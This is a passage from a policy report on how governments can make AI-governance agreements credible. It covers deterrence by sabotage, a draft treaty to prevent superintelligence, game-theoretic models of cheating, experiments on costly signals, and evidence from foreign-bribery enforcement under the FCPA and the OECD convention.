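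Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance disables the rival's AI project. It might begin with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the default situation between AI powers, because such projects are easy to sabotage, and that it doesn't need a lengthy treaty negotiation. Each side does have to know that the other is ready to act. The threat of sabotage also gives states leverage to demand inspections.

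Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that the mere threat of sabotage could lead countries to police themselves. If so, domestic enforcement would be harder to interpret. A government that expects an attack on its data centers has a reason to stop a dangerous training run whether or not it is committed to an international agreement. A rival that sees the run stop therefore learns little about what the government would do if the threat disappeared.

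The most detailed proposal for enforcement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Each party would have to punish its own researchers for prohibited work. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making a party give up hardware, or calling for sanctions. If that failed, parties could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. They would have to explain each action publicly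 and stop once the threat had ended, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate.

The draft is weakest at enforcement against its two founding members, the United States and China, where the stakes are highest. Inspecting a suspected site at short notice requires a consensus of the Executive Council, so either founding member could apparently block an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own intelligence services and the right to take protective action. In practice, enforcement against either country would depend on the other's resolve.

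MIRI's researchers agree with Katzke and Futerman about the underlying game, calling a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and the incentives to cheat illusory. But they want to deter even leaders who wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. Such leaders see the race as a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game, and a visible penalty can deter them even if they never change their minds. Katzke and Futerman leave this case out by assuming that governments are rational and well informed.

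The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Katzke and Futerman rely on fear of war to keep states from racing, so the payoff for racing alone in their assurance game already includes a severe punishment. They dispute the need to write that punishment into a treaty, but their case for restraint would be weaker without the threat of war.

### How much is winning worth?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put numbers on the question. They study agreements that rely on AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove to outsiders how someone is using the chip, but their condition applies more widely. Set the value of mutual restraint at 1, and the value of both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. Let W be the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and q the chance that a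 state which cheats first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay if

W × (1 − d) × q < 1

With a W of 1.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think good monitoring could keep q below that limit, because a state that others catch quickly gets little head start and its chance of winning stays near 50%. If W is 2, the limit falls to 56%, but a 33% chance of catastrophe would raise it back to about 75%.

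Monitoring alone may not be enough to sustain an agreement, though. Even if detection were so fast that cheating gave no head start, a cheater's chance of winning (q) would still be about 50%. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement would then fail if winning were worth more than about 2.2 times as much as mutual restraint. Aarne and Petrie note that this ratio (W) could be between 2 and 10 if states valued additional territory and resources in proportion to the amount. They use 1.5 because they assume that states value additional gains much less than proportionally. They also acknowledge that the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which understates how attractive cheating would be to many leaders.

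Enforcement can affect q as well as beliefs about commitment. When a government prosecutes a company for hiding a large training run, it shows that hidden runs in that country get discovered. A rival can then expect to learn of cheating earlier, so it has a smaller head start to fear. Prosecution also makes it harder for a government to blame a secret state project on a rogue company.

### Deeper agreements and longer punishments

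In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that states nearly always face two problems in sequence. They have to bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, and then enforce it. He therefore objected to treating each area of international politics as one kind of game. He modeled the bargaining as a contest in which each side holds out for its preferred terms, and the enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which any detected cheating ends cooperation for good.

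In his model, an agreement is easier to enforce if states detect cheating quickly, care about the future and share the benefits fairly evenly. Suppose a state gains 5 a year from undetected cheating or 0.5 a year from an equal share of the agreement, and loses 1 a year without cooperation. If governments discount the future at 20% a year, a cheater ends up worse off as long as the other side discovers the cheating within about 17 months. If one side's share is worth only 0.2 a year, its cheating must be discovered within about 13 months. An AI agreement that freezes the leader's advantage would therefore need faster detection than an even one. The threat to end cooperation doesn't work if the cheater can win outright before anyone responds, which is what many people fear about superintelligence.

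Enforcement also affects the bargaining. States that expect any agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, and may concede points they don't intend to honor. A government that has shown it can control its own developers gives a rival some reason to take negotiations seriously. But better enforcement also makes the terms matter more, because both sides will be held to them. In Fearon's model, governments that care more about the future therefore hold out for longer. With the costs above, and a choice between a 60–40 split in one side's favor and the reverse, a dispute that isn't settled at once lasts about four months on average at a discount rate of 20%, and about 17 months at 5%.

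Scholars of compliance disagree about how often states need enforcement. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes found that states generally comply with their treaties, for reasons that have little to do with punishment. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous texts, limited capacity, and social or economic changes that governments couldn't control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. They distrusted sanctions, which only major powers can impose alone and which may set off a chain of retaliation.

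Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply with treaties but disputed the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who compares two districts' orchestras, finds that the one with fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But that orchestra may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to choose ones they can keep. Most treaties ask for little more than governments would have done anyway, so governments have little to gain by breaking them.

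Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and cheating is punished with high tariffs on both sides. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a tariff cut of 5%. Longer punishments can support deeper cuts, but even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is general, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as a treaty gets deeper.

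The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 requires almost nothing of either government, so perfect compliance with it would be poor evidence that they could keep to a cap on AI training. A cap would be a much deeper agreement because both would have to give up something they badly want, and it is hard to find treaties that have got governments to do this without enforcement.

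Chayes and Chayes are more useful for interpreting inaction. In the earlier example, observers who saw a government let a violation pass lowered their estimate of its commitment from 30% to about 10%. Suppose half of all governments, committed or not, have no agency able to bring a case. Inaction then lowers the estimate only to 22%, while enforcement still raises it to 63%. A rival should therefore find out whether a government was able to enforce the rule before treating inaction as bad faith, for example by offering technical help. If the government still does nothing once it has the staff and the legal powers, inability no longer explains its inaction.

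### Charging governments to join

An agreement can also require governments to prove they are reliable before they join. Martin (2010) observes in *International Institutions* that most institutions are weak, because they penalize broken promises but not enough to deter every state. Military allies, for example, fail to honor their commitments in about a quarter of wars. If states can join such an institution without giving anything up, unreliable ones join too, gain the others' cooperation and then cheat.

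Suppose cooperation is worth 6 to a reliable state and 3 to an unreliable one, while cheating is worth 4 to either, a gain of 9 minus a punishment of 5. The reliable state then prefers to cooperate and the unreliable one prefers to cheat. Requiring a sacrifice to join worth between 4 and 6 keeps out the unreliable state without deterring the reliable one. If the sacrifice is worth less than 4, both may join, and if it is worth more than 6, neither does.

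In this model, punishment and signaling are partly substitutes. If the punishment rises from 5 to 7, cheating is worth only 2, and even the unreliable state cooperates once it has joined. An entry test is then wasteful because members no longer need to know which kind of state they are admitting. It is also wasteful if members are already confident that an applicant is reliable. Martin finds some support for the model in trade. Mexico negotiated terms to join the world trading system in 1979 but did not join, and when it tried again in 1985, the members demanded much more. She calls this evidence preliminary, and the members may simply have used their bargaining power to extract concessions.

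To test reliability, members of an AI agreement might admit a government only after it had applied the rules to one of its own leading developers. But a government with no leading developer could not meet this test, and one with a single national champion would sacrifice far more to meet it than one with five competing companies. A uniform test would therefore separate governments by the structure of their industries as well as by their reliability.

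### The case against acting first

The main objection to acting before an agreement exists comes from environmental economics. In *Global Environmental Problems* (1991), Michael Hoel argued that when one country cuts pollution on its own, others may respond by doing less, and that these early cuts can weaken a later treaty.

A small example shows the first effect. Suppose two countries share a pollution problem, and each additional unit of cleanup is worth less than the one before. If A is the total cleanup so far, another unit is worth 12 − A to each country. Cleaning up another unit costs a country 2a, where a is the amount it has already cleaned up. Acting separately, each cleans up 3 units. If one raises its cleanup to 6, further cleanup is worth less to the other, which cuts back to 2. The total rises from 6 to 8 instead of 9, because free riding cancels a third of the additional cleanup.

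The prisoner's dilemma above shows how early action can spoil a treaty. If neither government has acted, both receive 2, and each would receive 4 under an enforceable treaty. If one has already restrained itself irrevocably, it can no longer offer that restraint in exchange for the other's, and the other would drop from 5 to 4 by signing. In the assurance game, the same step helps, because the rival receives 3 by racing alone and 4 by restraining itself too.

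In AI, rivals may use a country's restraint to catch up, as well as free ride on it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In a post on countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI warns that less careful companies there could undercut companies that bear the costs of compliance, and that the undercut companies would then lobby their own governments against joining. To change these payoffs, MIRI proposes giving members access to shared computing power for approved uses, while cutting off outsiders' access to advanced chips and banning imports of their AI services.

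Hoel's argument leaves out what other governments might learn from early action, which two later articles address. Urs Steiner Brandt showed in *Unilateral Actions, the Case of International Environmental Problems* (2004) that a country which knows cleanup is cheap can reveal this by acting first. If costs are similar elsewhere, other countries learn that their own cleanup is probably cheap too, and may do more instead of less. Michael Jakob and Kai Lessmann, in *Signaling in International Environmental Agreements* (2012), considered countries that are unsure how much others value the environment. Early action can reveal that a country values it highly, which can make later cooperation possible.

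The two replies suggest different lessons from the same AI case. If a regulator makes a leading developer delay a model for safety testing and the company loses few customers, other governments can learn that testing is affordable, even if they distrust the regulator's motives. But because the loss is small, the case is a weak signal of commitment. A case that nearly ruins the company shows more commitment but also suggests that the rule is expensive to follow, which may discourage other governments.

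Hoel's objection is strongest against an unconditional national halt, which gives rivals time to catch up and leaves the government little to offer in negotiations. Enforcing one rule against one company concedes much less, because AI development can continue within the rule and the government can still offer a general cap in exchange for the same from its rival. The government can also make its restraint conditional. Katzke and Futerman describe a commitment to cooperate as long as the other side does, and a law could do this by imposing a training cap that lapses after a year unless the rival adopts one too. The rival would then have to choose between mutual restraint and mutual racing, because it could race alone for at most a year.

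## Laboratory and survey experiments on costly signals

Signaling theory assumes that rivals can work out what a costly act reveals. Researchers can rarely test this assumption in real cases, but in experiments they can decide which participants are committed and observe how other participants judge them. Most of the scenarios involve territory, troops or money rather than AI, and many test resolve rather than restraint.

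### Do costly threats convince the people who receive them?

Three experiments in Quek (2016), *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, only partly supported the theory. People randomly given high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but the people who received their signals did not yield as the senders expected. Quek's doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), appears to describe the same experiments in more detail. In two of them, 339 American adults online and 64 MIT students in a laboratory played a game for money. The third was a survey of 635 adults, who rated the credibility of a threat in an international crisis.

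In the game, a sender threatens to fight unless the receiver stays out of a contest for a prize. Half of the senders are genuine and always fight if challenged, and the other half never do. A receiver who stays out gets 6 points. One who challenges the sender gets 10 points if the sender was bluffing and 2 if not, which also averages 6, so without more information neither choice is better.

The sender can also attach a cost of 2 points to the threat. A bluffer can earn at most 3 points before this cost, so a costly threat leaves a bluffer with at most 1 point, while a costless one guarantees at least 2. Only a genuine sender should therefore attach the cost, and a receiver who follows this reasoning will always stay out after a costly threat and always confront the sender after a costless one.

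Receivers were as likely to stay out when the threat was costless as when it was costly. In his later article on the four kinds of cost, Quek reported that costless threats, which should have deterred nobody, deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

These receivers could see the payoffs on their screens, which no foreign ministry can. If people miss the inference even then, a government that sacrifices a leading company's revenue may overestimate how much its rivals will conclude from it. However, the sacrifice in the game was only two points, worth 20 cents online and a dollar in the laboratory, and receivers may have judged the threat by the size of the cost instead of asking who would be willing to pay it.

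Quek tested the effect of the size of the cost in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. He randomly assigned each person one of the four kinds of cost and one of three amounts, 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. People then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

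| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more credible. The evidence for high installment costs is weak, since they raised the rating by 0.35, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Low costs of these three kinds didn't raise credibility. Ratings fell slightly, as Fearon's conjecture about half-hearted signals would predict, but each fall was small enough to be chance. Only reducible costs raised credibility whether they were high or low.

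Part of the advantage of reducible costs may come from the wording of the questions. In the first column, all four groups read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap of 1.34 is larger than the whole effect of a high sunk cost. The reducible-cost group started lowest and, at the highest cost, ended almost level with the tied-hands group. Perhaps mentioning what X would lose by breaking its word, even when the answer was nothing, made X sound more committed.

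The safest conclusion for AI enforcement is that a token fine adds little or nothing as a signal of commitment. But these respondents had no stake in the dispute between two unnamed countries, whereas a rival government would have a large stake in an AI agreement.

### Politicians, hawks and rival publics

Politicians seem to respond to costly signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) describes a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a country look more resolved, to the politicians and to the public. *Resolve in international politics* (Kertzer 2019), a talk on this line of research, gives the Knesset sample as 89 current and former members, 64% of whom had served on the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee.

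But the politicians disagreed about how much credibility a signal deserved. Their general attitudes to foreign policy, rather than their military or political experience, explained the disagreement. A government that hopes its enforcement will reassure a rival therefore can't assume that officials will read it correctly just because they are experienced.

Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, varied many features of a country at once to see which ones affected how resolved people thought it was. Americans paid attention to the country's signals, but also to its capabilities, its stake in the dispute and its past behavior. They considered democracies less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision-makers. If officials in Beijing think the same way, an American sanction will convey less resolve than an equally costly Chinese one.

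People are more resistant to signals of restraint. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals pushed opinions further apart because the people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds.

Suppose doves in a rival government think there is a 50% chance that Washington is committed to an AI agreement, and hawks think there is a 20% chance. After Washington shuts down a leading model, the doves raise their estimate to 70% and the hawks don't change theirs. In the assurance game, restraint is the better choice only if the chance of commitment is above two-thirds, so the doves now favor restraint and the hawks still don't. If the hawks make the decision, the shutdown does not change the outcome, even though the average estimate in that government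 has risen by several points. The signal has to persuade the people who decide, and in a hostile government they may be the hardest to persuade.

People also seem to need less evidence of hostility than of goodwill. In the *Quick on the Draw* survey experiment, a representative sample of Americans concluded that a foreign country had aggressive intentions when it mobilized a small part of its army, but did not conclude that it was conciliatory even when it withdrew a large part. If foreign officials share this bias, a minor prosecution for chip smuggling could confirm their suspicions of the United States, and a painful case against an American developer would not dispel them, even if the government brought both in the same month.

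It is uncertain whether Chinese audiences share the bias. The closest evidence is from *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), in which Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States. They studied security-dilemma thinking, in which each side acts for defensive reasons and fails to realize how its actions look to the other. Respondents in both countries showed it, especially those in China. Prompting people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, but often toward escalation. Explaining the safety reasons for an export control may therefore calm the Chinese public less than American officials would hope. The experiments did not test officials, who have access to better information and may face different pressures.

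### People who pay to punish

Enforcement is more like punishing a wrongdoer than threatening a rival. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people trust someone more for punishing a wrong done to somebody else, and whether punishers deserve that trust.

The online game had two stages. In the first, one player decided whether to share money with another, and a bystander could pay to punish the first player for being selfish. In the second, a newcomer who knew what the bystander had done decided how much of a sum of money to send the bystander. The money tripled on the way, and the bystander then chose how much to return, so the newcomer could gain a lot or lose everything sent.

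Among the 397 pairs who played this version, 41% of bystanders punished selfishness. Newcomers sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than bystanders who hadn't punished. Punishers also returned 8 percentage points more, so the extra trust was at least partly justified.

Both differences almost vanished when bystanders had another way to show their character. In a second version, with 393 pairs, each bystander also played a round in which they could share their own money with someone. Fewer bystanders punished (30%), and those who did were trusted only 4 percentage points more than those who didn't. Punishers were also no more generous in returning money. Sharing remained a strong signal. Bystanders who shared received 37 percentage points more than those who didn't and returned 22 points more, close to the 39 and 25 points in a third version where sharing was the only signal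 available.

Jordan and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which trustworthy people usually lose less by punishing, for instance because they have more partners to protect them against retaliation. Suppose the expected harm from trusting a stranger is twice the expected benefit, so trusting isn't worthwhile without further evidence. If trustworthy people are four times as likely as others to punish, seeing the stranger punish someone makes trusting them worthwhile, because four to one exceeds two to one. But if the stranger also passed up a chance to share, which untrustworthy people do three times as often as trustworthy people, the combined evidence is only four to three in the stranger's favor, which is too weak to justify trust.

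In AI policy, the nearest equivalent to sharing is a government restraining its own leading developer, because the government bears the loss and other countries gain some safety. Penalizing a foreign developer is closer to punishing a stranger. A government with large AI companies at home can do either, so observers have good reason to discount its foreign cases if it never brings a domestic one. A government with no large developer has no such domestic case to bring, so its cases against foreign companies may be better evidence of commitment, although it probably loses less by bringing them.

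The experiment is an imperfect match for AI enforcement. Newcomers in the game had no history with the bystander and no reason to suspect a hidden motive, and the bystander punished a stranger rather than a member of the same group. A fine on a national champion is both punishment and self-restraint, and no act in the experiment was both.

People can also reward uninformative effort. In an experiment on promises, Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found that recipients trusted a promise more often when it had taken the sender more effort to make. These senders were not significantly more trustworthy, and recipients, when asked directly, didn't expect them to be. In Quek's game, by contrast, people ignored an informative cost. A long and expensive investigation might likewise impress foreign officials even if it is weak evidence of whether the government will keep an agreement.

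### Leading by example and giving up an advantage

A government can also hope that others will follow its example. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund tested this in 2007 with a public-goods game, in which each player's contribution benefits everyone. When only the leader knew how much contributions were worth, letting the follower see the leader's contribution before deciding raised total contributions and earnings. It had no effect on these totals when both players knew what contributions were worth.

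The followers were therefore responding to information, not simply copying the leader or reciprocating. This supports Brandt's argument that early action can show others how cheap a measure is, but only if they don't already know. The leader in the game also wanted the follower to do well, since both gained from contributions. A rival that suspects Washington of wanting to slow it down would have more reason to ignore the example.

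In another laboratory game, Quek let players give up a future advantage. Two countries bargain over a 10-point prize in two stages, and a war in either stage takes 2 points from each. At first they are equally strong, so each would win half the prize in a war and end with 3 points. In the second stage one country becomes stronger, and its rival would end a war with only 1 point. The rival knows it will have to accept a poor deal later, so it does better to fight at once.

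The rising country could prevent this by cutting its military investment in the first stage, which kept the two sides equal. Players in that role did so in half of the games. War followed in 20% of the games with a cut and 77% of those without one.

This is encouraging, given Patell and Guest's worry that fear of a future AI power could start a war. But the players chose whether to cut, so those who did may also have been more peaceable in other ways, such as by making better offers. The cut also worked through payoffs, because once it had happened, the weaker side was safe whatever it thought of the other player's character. The parallel in AI is a limit on what a country can build.

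Quek found a similarly large effect when he changed only the payoffs and no player sent a signal. He randomly assigned some players to a game in which a third country could attack after any war and take what the other two had won. War broke out in 22% of these games, compared with 75% of the games without the third country. The survival of an AI agreement with strong outside penalties is therefore poor evidence that its members have come to trust one another.

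### From survey respondents to governments

Many participants in these studies were ordinary people recruited online, while enforcement has to convince officials. This difference may matter less than it appears to. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, analyzed 162 pairs of treatments from experiments run on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions.

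A bigger difference is that officials work in groups. Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes (2025), in *Diplomacy by Committee*, ran a large experiment in which people assessed an adversary's resolve either alone or with others. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals did and changed them less in response to new information, including costly signals. First impressions may therefore influence officials more than later signals do. A regulator's first major case, or its first decision to let a violation pass, could shape a rival government's view for years, and a much more expensive case later might do little to change it.

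*Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) found that a team's voting rule also significantly affected outcomes, even when the payoffs were the same. Individuals and teams of five played a bluffing game in which a threatened country, either strong or weak, decides whether to give in or escalate, and the country that made the threat then decides whether to fight or back down. Some teams decided by majority vote, while others fought unless all five members voted against it.

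The standard equilibrium, which assumes that each side acts as a single calculating player, predicted the results poorly. A model in which weak countries and their opponents chose by coin toss fitted the data better. Teams were more likely than individuals to choose the best response to what their opponents actually did, but this didn't bring the outcomes closer to the equilibrium. Quek's signaling game relies on the same equilibrium concept, so the exact thresholds in such models deserve little confidence as forecasts. It may also matter whether a rival's security council needs a majority or a consensus before it accepts that another country is committed.

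Experiments also leave out most of the context of a real decision. Brutger, Kertzer, Renshon and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, repeated several survey experiments with more or less background information. Presenting the situation as hypothetical made no substantive difference, but adding context weakened the effects. Quek's results, which come from a bare story about Countries X and Z, may therefore overstate how much a costly act would change people's minds in a real AI dispute, when they would also be following other news about it.

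Threats are also simpler for observers to judge than enforcement is. Quek's respondents only had to judge whether a country would carry out the threat it had just made. When a government fines a developer, a rival has to judge whether this completed act is evidence that the government will keep a different promise, such as a cap on training runs. The trust game is closer to the enforcement case, because newcomers had to infer from a punishment how someone would handle their money.

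These experiments differ most from AI enforcement in the sender's motive. A sender in Quek's game had no reason to give up 2 points except to be believed. A government that takes a foreign model off the market may have protectionist or political motives, and its rivals know this.

Researchers could test how much protectionist motives matter to observers by describing a government that withdraws an AI model at a stated cost, and randomly varying who owns the model and whether a domestic competitor gains. If the theory is right, observers should find the government less credible when a domestic competitor gains, even at the same stated cost. If their ratings depend only on the cost, governments could win credibility through protectionist enforcement that is not evidence of their commitment.

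## Statistical studies of how governments respond

Participants in experiments usually judge invented countries, so researchers have to use historical records to learn how real governments respond to enforcement. In those records, prosecutors chose their targets for their own reasons. Some of the best records concern the bribery of foreign officials. Regulating this bribery also resembles regulating AI, because each government benefits when other countries' companies obey the rule and is tempted to be lenient with its own.

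### The American bribery law and the OECD convention

After the Watergate scandal, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found that more than 400 American companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars bribing foreign officials. In 1977, Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which made such bribes a crime for American companies and for foreign companies that list their shares in the United States.

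For two decades, American authorities seldom used the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). They feared that strict enforcement would cost American companies business while foreign competitors kept bribing, according to *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, an article in the Texas Law Review. Until the early 1990s, many countries let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes.

The United States therefore pressed for an agreement within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention followed in 1997 and took effect in 1999. Its members must make foreign bribery a crime, and they may not let national economic interests influence a prosecution. No international prosecutor enforces the convention, but members review one another's enforcement, and several of them can prosecute the same bribe.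 American negotiators had argued for this overlap because they worried that other governments would not enforce the convention.

By the end of 2008, only ten of the other 33 original signatories to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had completed even one foreign bribery case. The United States became far more active, which Brewster (2017) attributes to the convention. Once its main competitors had also outlawed foreign bribery, American prosecutors could pursue American companies and their foreign rivals alike, so enforcement put American business at less of a disadvantage. This also made enforcement a weaker signal of restraint, because prosecuting an American exporter was a much smaller sacrifice by 2005 than it would have been in 1980.

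The largest early case was against Siemens, a German engineering company that had made more than $805 million in corrupt payments. German police acted first, raiding its headquarters in 2006. Siemens then reported possible violations to the American authorities, and the two countries shared their findings. In 2008 the company paid about $800 million to each country. The American settlement was more than fifteen times the next largest FCPA settlement.

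Enforcement was less cooperative in the case against BAE, a British arms manufacturer. In 2006, Tony Blair's government stopped a Serious Fraud Office investigation into payments to Saudi officials, citing national security. The United States opened its own investigation, and British prosecutors then began a new one into alleged bribery in Tanzania. BAE eventually paid $400 million in the United States and $50 million in Britain.

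American officials said openly that they wanted such cases to influence other governments. Alice Fisher, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that by enforcing the FCPA "we are demonstrating our commitment to combating global corruption" and setting an example for other countries. This is almost exactly what this report means by demonstrative enforcement.

### Does an American case lead to a domestic one?

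In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) ran the first statistical test of whether American cases had this effect. They followed the convention's original signatories from 1998 to 2008. For each year, they recorded whether each country that had not yet enforced its own bribery law did so, and whether the United States had already acted against one of its companies. This method, called event history analysis, includes countries that never enforced their laws and can control for other differences between countries.

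Their abstract reports that countries with an American case were "twenty times more likely" to enforce their own law. The passage that Farrell (2012) quotes in *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* shows that this refers to the odds of a first case rather than its probability. The effect would still be very large. If a country has a 3% chance of bringing its first case in a given year, multiplying the odds by 21 raises the chance to about 39%, or thirteen times the original figure.

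Kaczmarek and Newman suggest three ways an American case could lead a government that usually does nothing to act. Companies see that someone may punish them, domestic investigators find it easier to get money and political support, and opposition parties gain a scandal to campaign on. These all work through domestic politics and don't require anyone to change their opinion of Washington's commitment.

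Another, simpler explanation is that countries whose companies do a lot of business in corrupt places produce more bribery cases for both American and domestic prosecutors. Germany and Britain, the two examples that motivated the study, are both large exporters to such places. The American case may therefore have come first without causing the domestic one.

Acorn and Allen (2024), in *Transnational Legal Spillover*, tested this explanation and found that the earlier result did not hold. Their 2021 working paper, which gives the estimates in detail, covers 29 countries up to 2018 and uses official OECD records instead of the unofficial reports used in the earlier study. It measures exposure to corruption by adding up each country's exports to countries that score badly on a corruption index. It counts later years of enforcement as well as the first, because a government that has really changed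 course should keep bringing cases. Hungary, for example, completed more than two dozen actions, but all came from one investigation, while Finland completed a few cases over many years.

The table shows how much an American case multiplied the likelihood of a domestic case in each version of the test. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Version of the test | First domestic case | Later domestic cases |
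|---|---|---|
| Kaczmarek and Newman, 1998–2008 | 21 | Not estimated |
| Acorn and Allen, similar approach with new data | 4.5 | Not estimated |
| Counting repeated enforcement | 2.9 | 1.8 (could be chance) |
| Also accounting for exposure to corruption | 1.6 (could be chance) | 1.2 (could be chance) |

Most of the drop comes from better data. In the earlier example, an effect of 4.5 would raise the chance of a first case from 3% to about 12%, still a large increase. Accounting for exposure to corruption then removes any clear effect.

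American cases may still have had some influence. The estimate is 1.6, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from roughly a halving to more than a fourfold increase. The data include only 18 first cases, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect. Even so, the twentyfold figure is not a sound basis for predicting how governments will respond to AI enforcement.

The working paper also contains a weak test of leading by example. If governments enforce because others do, a country should become more likely to act when a larger share of OECD members have brought a case. Acorn and Allen found no such increase in any version of their model.

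### Shared evidence, shared fines and free riding

Even where an American case did lead a foreign government to bring its own, that government may have learned nothing about American commitment. Foreign bribery is hard to investigate because the witnesses and bank records are spread across several countries. When American investigators share their findings, a prosecutor in Paris or Bern can bring a case that would otherwise have been too expensive. An AI regulator could help its counterparts in the same way by sharing evidence that a company hid a training run.

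Governments also want some control over the punishment of their largest companies. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* describes their motives as mainly defensive. They saw American prosecutors deciding how to punish major employers and exporters, and several changed their own procedures so they could settle cases as quickly as the Americans do.

Foreign governments also have a financial reason to take part in American bribery cases. Since 2016 the Justice Department has often reduced a company's American penalty by the amount the company pays to cooperating foreign authorities. In 2017 the department set a penalty of $422.2 million for Keppel Offshore & Marine, a Singaporean company that had bribed officials of Brazil's state oil company. Brazil received half of this, and Singapore and the United States received a quarter each. If Singapore had not taken part, it would presumably have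 received nothing, and Keppel might have paid just as much.

This kind of sharing can't explain Kaczmarek and Newman's result, because their data end in 2008 and the practice became regular only eight years later. It explains foreign participation in recent cases much better. It also suggests a practical design for AI enforcement, in which a government that fines a foreign developer offers the developer's home regulator part of the money in return for help. The home regulator would then have a reason to cooperate even if it distrusted the other government.

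The convention's own reviews are another possible cause. In *Pattern or Paranoia*, Luskin and Vuona (2026) attribute Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 and a French anti-corruption law of 2016 to criticism from the OECD working group. Acorn and Allen included two rounds of these reviews in their models and mostly found no clear effect on the number of years in which countries enforced. But a review could lead a government to pass a law that its prosecutors first use several years later.

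American enforcement may have discouraged other governments from enforcing their own laws. According to *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, most members left enforcement to the United States from 1999 to about 2015, and some referred evidence to American prosecutors instead of using it themselves. This is the kind of free riding that Hoel feared in environmental policy. If one government prosecutes AI companies from every country, other regulators could likewise stop enforcing the rules themselves.

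Many foreign observers also see the American cases as hostile. Nine of the ten largest FCPA settlements involve foreign companies. In a 2019 report for the French prime minister, Raphaël Gauvain, a member of parliament, accused the United States of "judicial protectionism" and of waging economic war on its allies.

Luskin and Vuona tested this accusation on 82 settlements and decisions not to prosecute from April 2016 to January 2025, 42 involving American companies and 40 involving foreign ones. Among companies with similar offenses, histories and levels of cooperation, they found no sign that either group received harsher treatment. They argue that foreign companies did worse on average because those companies were less willing to report themselves and cooperate. Choi and Davis, in *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, had found higher penalties for companies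 with foreign parents among cases resolved from 2004 to 2011, even though they also took into account how serious the bribery was.

Both studies start with cases that prosecutors had already chosen to pursue, so neither can rule out bias in that choice. An accusation of bias matters for signaling even if it is false. American prosecutors brought roughly as many cases against American companies as against foreign ones, but a senior French politician still saw a campaign against Europe. A government that enforces AI rules evenhandedly should expect some foreign politicians to notice only the cases against companies from their own countries.

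### The 2025 pause as a test

On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to review its existing FCPA cases and to open no new ones for 180 days, except those the attorney general approved. In the order, he complained of enforcement that "makes American companies less competitive". The same fear had held enforcement back before 1997, and Europeans were making the opposite complaint at the time of the order.

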